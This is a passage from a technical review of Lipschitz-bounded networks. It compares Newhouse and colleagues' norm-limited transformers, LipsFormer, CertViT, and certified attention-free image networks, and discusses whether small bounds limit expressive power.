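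The best-known result comes from the Shakespeare models, which predict one character at a time. A three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. A wider, six-layer published baseline had a loss of 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that its settings may not have been carefully tuned. Their lowest loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

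To reach these losses, they had to allow matrix norms of around 2 and give each residual layer half the learning rate of the next one, so that later layers trained more than earlier ones. They don't know why this was necessary.

### The 145-million-parameter models

The larger models started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model similar to GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. Newhouse and colleagues removed all normalisation, switched to weighted residual connections, and rescaled the attention scores. They replaced squared ReLU with GELU divided by 1.1289 and limited the norm of every matrix after each training step. In the table, the limits and bounds are in RMS units, and the last column gives the largest activation found.

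| Model | Limit on each norm | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 39.4% | none | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 21.2% | 10 | 14 |
| Hard capping | 8 | 34.8% | $10^{105}$ | 71 |
| Soft capping | 8 | 36.5% | $10^{110}$ | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 36.2% | $10^{134}$ | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 39.5% | $10^{264}$ | 160 |

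The last model matched the baseline but needed 2.8 billion tokens of text instead of 0.7 billion. Training diverged when the same architecture had no norm limits. The limits therefore stabilised training, as normalisation usually does, even when the resulting bound was far too large to certify anything.

The paper divides each feed-forward bound by 1.1289, but its derivation supports the product without this division. Removing it would raise the bound of 10 by well under 10% and the bound of $10^{264}$ by a factor of at most 4.3.

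The bound for a given accuracy has also changed. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis dated two months before the paper, reports bounds of 4 at 60% accuracy, 600 at 21% and $10^{274}$ at 39.4%. The bound at 21% accuracy fell from 600 in the thesis to 10 in the paper.

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160, which suggests that the bound of $10^{264}$ is very loose. With a limit of 16 on both projections, the worst-case formula allows each feed-forward sublayer to multiply the RMS size of a token's vector by about 10.4. Twelve sublayers could therefore multiply it by more than $10^{12}$, even without attention.

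But small activations don't imply a small Lipschitz constant. The function $\sin(1000x)$ stays between −1 and 1, yet its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. The batch also contains only ordinary text, so other inputs might produce larger activations. Part of the contrast with the baseline may come from the change of activation function. If the baseline's 148,480 is an output of squared ReLU, the value before squaring was only about 385.

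### LipsFormer and CertViT

Two earlier projects tried to give vision transformers finite bounds. They differ from Newhouse and colleagues' approach in what they do to the weights.

*LipsFormer* replaces the components that can have unlimited sensitivity. Its substitute for LayerNorm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it can't amplify small differences between nearly constant vectors. Its attention scores are cosine similarities, which stay within a fixed range because they depend only on the angle between query and key. It also weights the residual connections and initializes its matrices with limited spectral norm, but it doesn't enforce that limit afterward because it was designed to stabilize training rather than to support certification.

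With cosine similarity, the problem occurs instead when a query or key is close to zero, because dividing by its length is very sensitive there. A small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the sensitivity finite, but the official code sets it to zero, which may leave the model without a finite bound. When Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt the design for web text, they used $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which makes the first term of the attention bound about 390 million times the norm of the key matrix. Their trained version had a bound of about $10^{129}$ and an accuracy of 30.1%, while soft capping gave a bound of $10^{110}$ and an accuracy of 36.5%.

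*CertViT* starts from an existing vision transformer, which avoids the computation of training one from scratch. It first replaces dot-product attention with L2 attention, then works on each layer separately:

1. It records the layer's inputs and outputs on a set of training images.
2. It moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount $\beta$ and sets weights smaller than $\beta$ to zero.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the layer still approximately reproduces the recorded outputs.
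4. It repeats the last two steps, and finally fine-tunes the whole network.

The shrinking step reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which is an upper bound on the spectral norm but usually a loose one. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, $\beta=0.1$ lowers the norm from 2.92 to 2.77. The procedure can run on all layers in parallel because it needs only each layer's own recorded inputs and outputs.

The abstract of *CertViT* reports better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-trained networks, but its evidence for the pre-trained transformers is robustness against standard attacks. This is weaker than certified accuracy because a model that resists one attack may not resist another. *CertViT* also uses a slightly low value for the maximum slope of GELU, which leaves a small gap in any certificate that relies on it.

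### Certified image networks without attention

The strongest certified results come from networks that avoid both attention and the loose residual rule. When a residual branch contains an activation function, as a feed-forward sublayer does, this rule bounds the sum by 1 plus the usual bound on the branch. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoided the rule by moving the activation from the branch to after the addition. Before the activation, the block then computes $x+Wx$, a single linear map whose norm $\|I+W\|$ can be found directly.

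For a large square Gaussian matrix $W$ with spectral norm 1, random matrix theory gives $\|I+W\|\approx1.76$, while the usual bound, $1+\|W\|$, gives 2. Over twelve blocks, the product is about 880 instead of 4,096. Each block is less expressive on its own because its branch is linear, so Hu and colleagues use more blocks.

Training has to produce large margins as well as a small bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues' method added a penalty to the scores of wrong classes during training, and later methods refine that idea. Hu and colleagues found that penalising only the strongest rival class works poorly when there are many classes, because the strongest rival keeps changing. With 200 classes, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images during the first 100 epochs, compared with about 10% with ten classes. Their loss function therefore raises the scores of all the rivals at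 once, each only by as much as the margin can currently withstand, up to the target radius.

With these changes, they certified the following accuracies at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

| Dataset | Classes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 41.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 33.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 35.0% |

They describe the ImageNet result as the first from a fast deterministic method. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose as they made the network deeper, but adding depth did not improve three earlier designs.

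They also tried linear residual blocks in transformers. The blocks tightened the bounds on the residual connections, but attention was a bigger obstacle. None of the Lipschitz substitutes for attention that they tested came close to the certified robustness of their attention-free network, so a better feed-forward bound wasn't enough to make these transformers competitive.

*LipShiFT* (2025) avoids attention but keeps much of the rest of the transformer design. It builds on ShiftViT, which replaces attention with a fixed shift that gives each image position some of its neighbours' features. According to its abstract, large inputs and high-dimensional attention are the main bottlenecks for certified transformers. The abstract also says that training for large margins acts as a strong regulariser when successive layers have limited weights, making it harder for the model to fit the data closely.

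LipNeXt (2026), an image network by Hu and two co-authors, scales the same approach to billions of parameters. As Brau and colleagues describe it, each mixing layer computes $R^\top S(Rx)$. The orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates the features at each position, $S$ shifts some of them to neighbouring positions, and $R^\top$ rotates the features back. None of these operations changes a vector's length, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any width, and stacking such layers does not increase the bound. The optimiser keeps $R$ orthogonal by moving along the set of orthogonal matrices.

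A shift moves features by the same distance whatever the input contains. Attention weights are computed by comparing the tokens themselves, which makes attention so sensitive. LipNeXt shows that model size is no longer the obstacle for image networks, but it offers no replacement for attention in a language model. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses reduced precision to save computation, so its bound depends on the rounding in the whole training pipeline.

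Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification. The experiments so far support this. *LipsFormer* aims for stability, and Newhouse and colleagues trained without normalisation but reported no certified radii for text. Brau and colleagues leave open whether stable training requires a limited Lipschitz constant, since ordinary transformers train successfully with other safeguards.

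### The dispute over expressive power

A common objection to small bounds is that they restrict what a network can learn. *CertViT* argues that global bounds over-regularise the training and reduce the network's capacity. The drop in accuracy from 39.4% to 21.2% in the 145-million-parameter models looks like a clear example.

Dividing any classifier's scores by its bound reduces the bound to 1 without changing the predictions. The most restricted model in the table multiplies its final scores by 8, so leaving out that step would reduce its bound from 10 to about 1.25 without changing its accuracy. In exact arithmetic, dividing the scores by the bound would reduce even a bound of $10^{264}$, which one of the models has, to 1.

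This reply is correct about the most probable token, but rescaling the scores leaves every certified radius unchanged. In practice, dividing ordinary scores by $10^{264}$ in 32-bit arithmetic also turns them all into zeros, so the classes tie. Sampling from a language model also requires the right probabilities, and dividing the scores by a large number makes all words almost equally likely unless a later step multiplies the scores back.

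The more serious restriction comes from limiting each matrix separately. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU sublayer can compute it as

$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Both matrices then have norm $\sqrt2$, and the two-matrix bound is 2. If each norm can be at most 1, the largest multiple of $|x|$ the sublayer can represent is $\tfrac12|x|$. Adding layers doesn't solve this, as Brau and colleagues cite a result by Anil and others that stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers can't represent $|x|$ at full slope.

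Sorting the hidden entries instead of applying ReLU removes this obstacle. Anil and others proved that networks with such an activation and limited norms can approximate any Lipschitz function with the same constant, though their proof uses the maximum norm rather than Euclidean length. A residual connection also works, since

$$|x|=x+2\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

This is the CPL layer with $W=-1$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved more generally that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can approximate, to any accuracy, any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues discuss this result in their tutorial.

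The theorem weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for language models. It covers only functions with a single output, whereas a language model outputs a score for each vocabulary entry. Brau and colleagues know of no proof for functions with several outputs. An approximation theorem also doesn't show that a network of practical size is enough, or that training will find the right weights.

Much of the accuracy lost by training for small bounds may come from using networks that are too small. Hu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly can require many more parameters than fitting it without restriction, by a factor equal to the number of input dimensions. They also note that perfect certified accuracy is possible in principle on many standard image datasets, because images of different classes lie far enough apart. Current networks fall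 well short of that. More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%.

The language-model results only loosely follow this pattern. On Shakespeare, Newhouse and colleagues got their best loss from models with norm limits, so a small bound doesn't always hurt. On web text, they had to raise the limit on each norm from 1 to 16 to match the baseline. They chose the norm limits and score scales by trial and error, so poor settings may explain part of the gap under tighter limits. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap arises because the limits themselves restrict what the model can learn.
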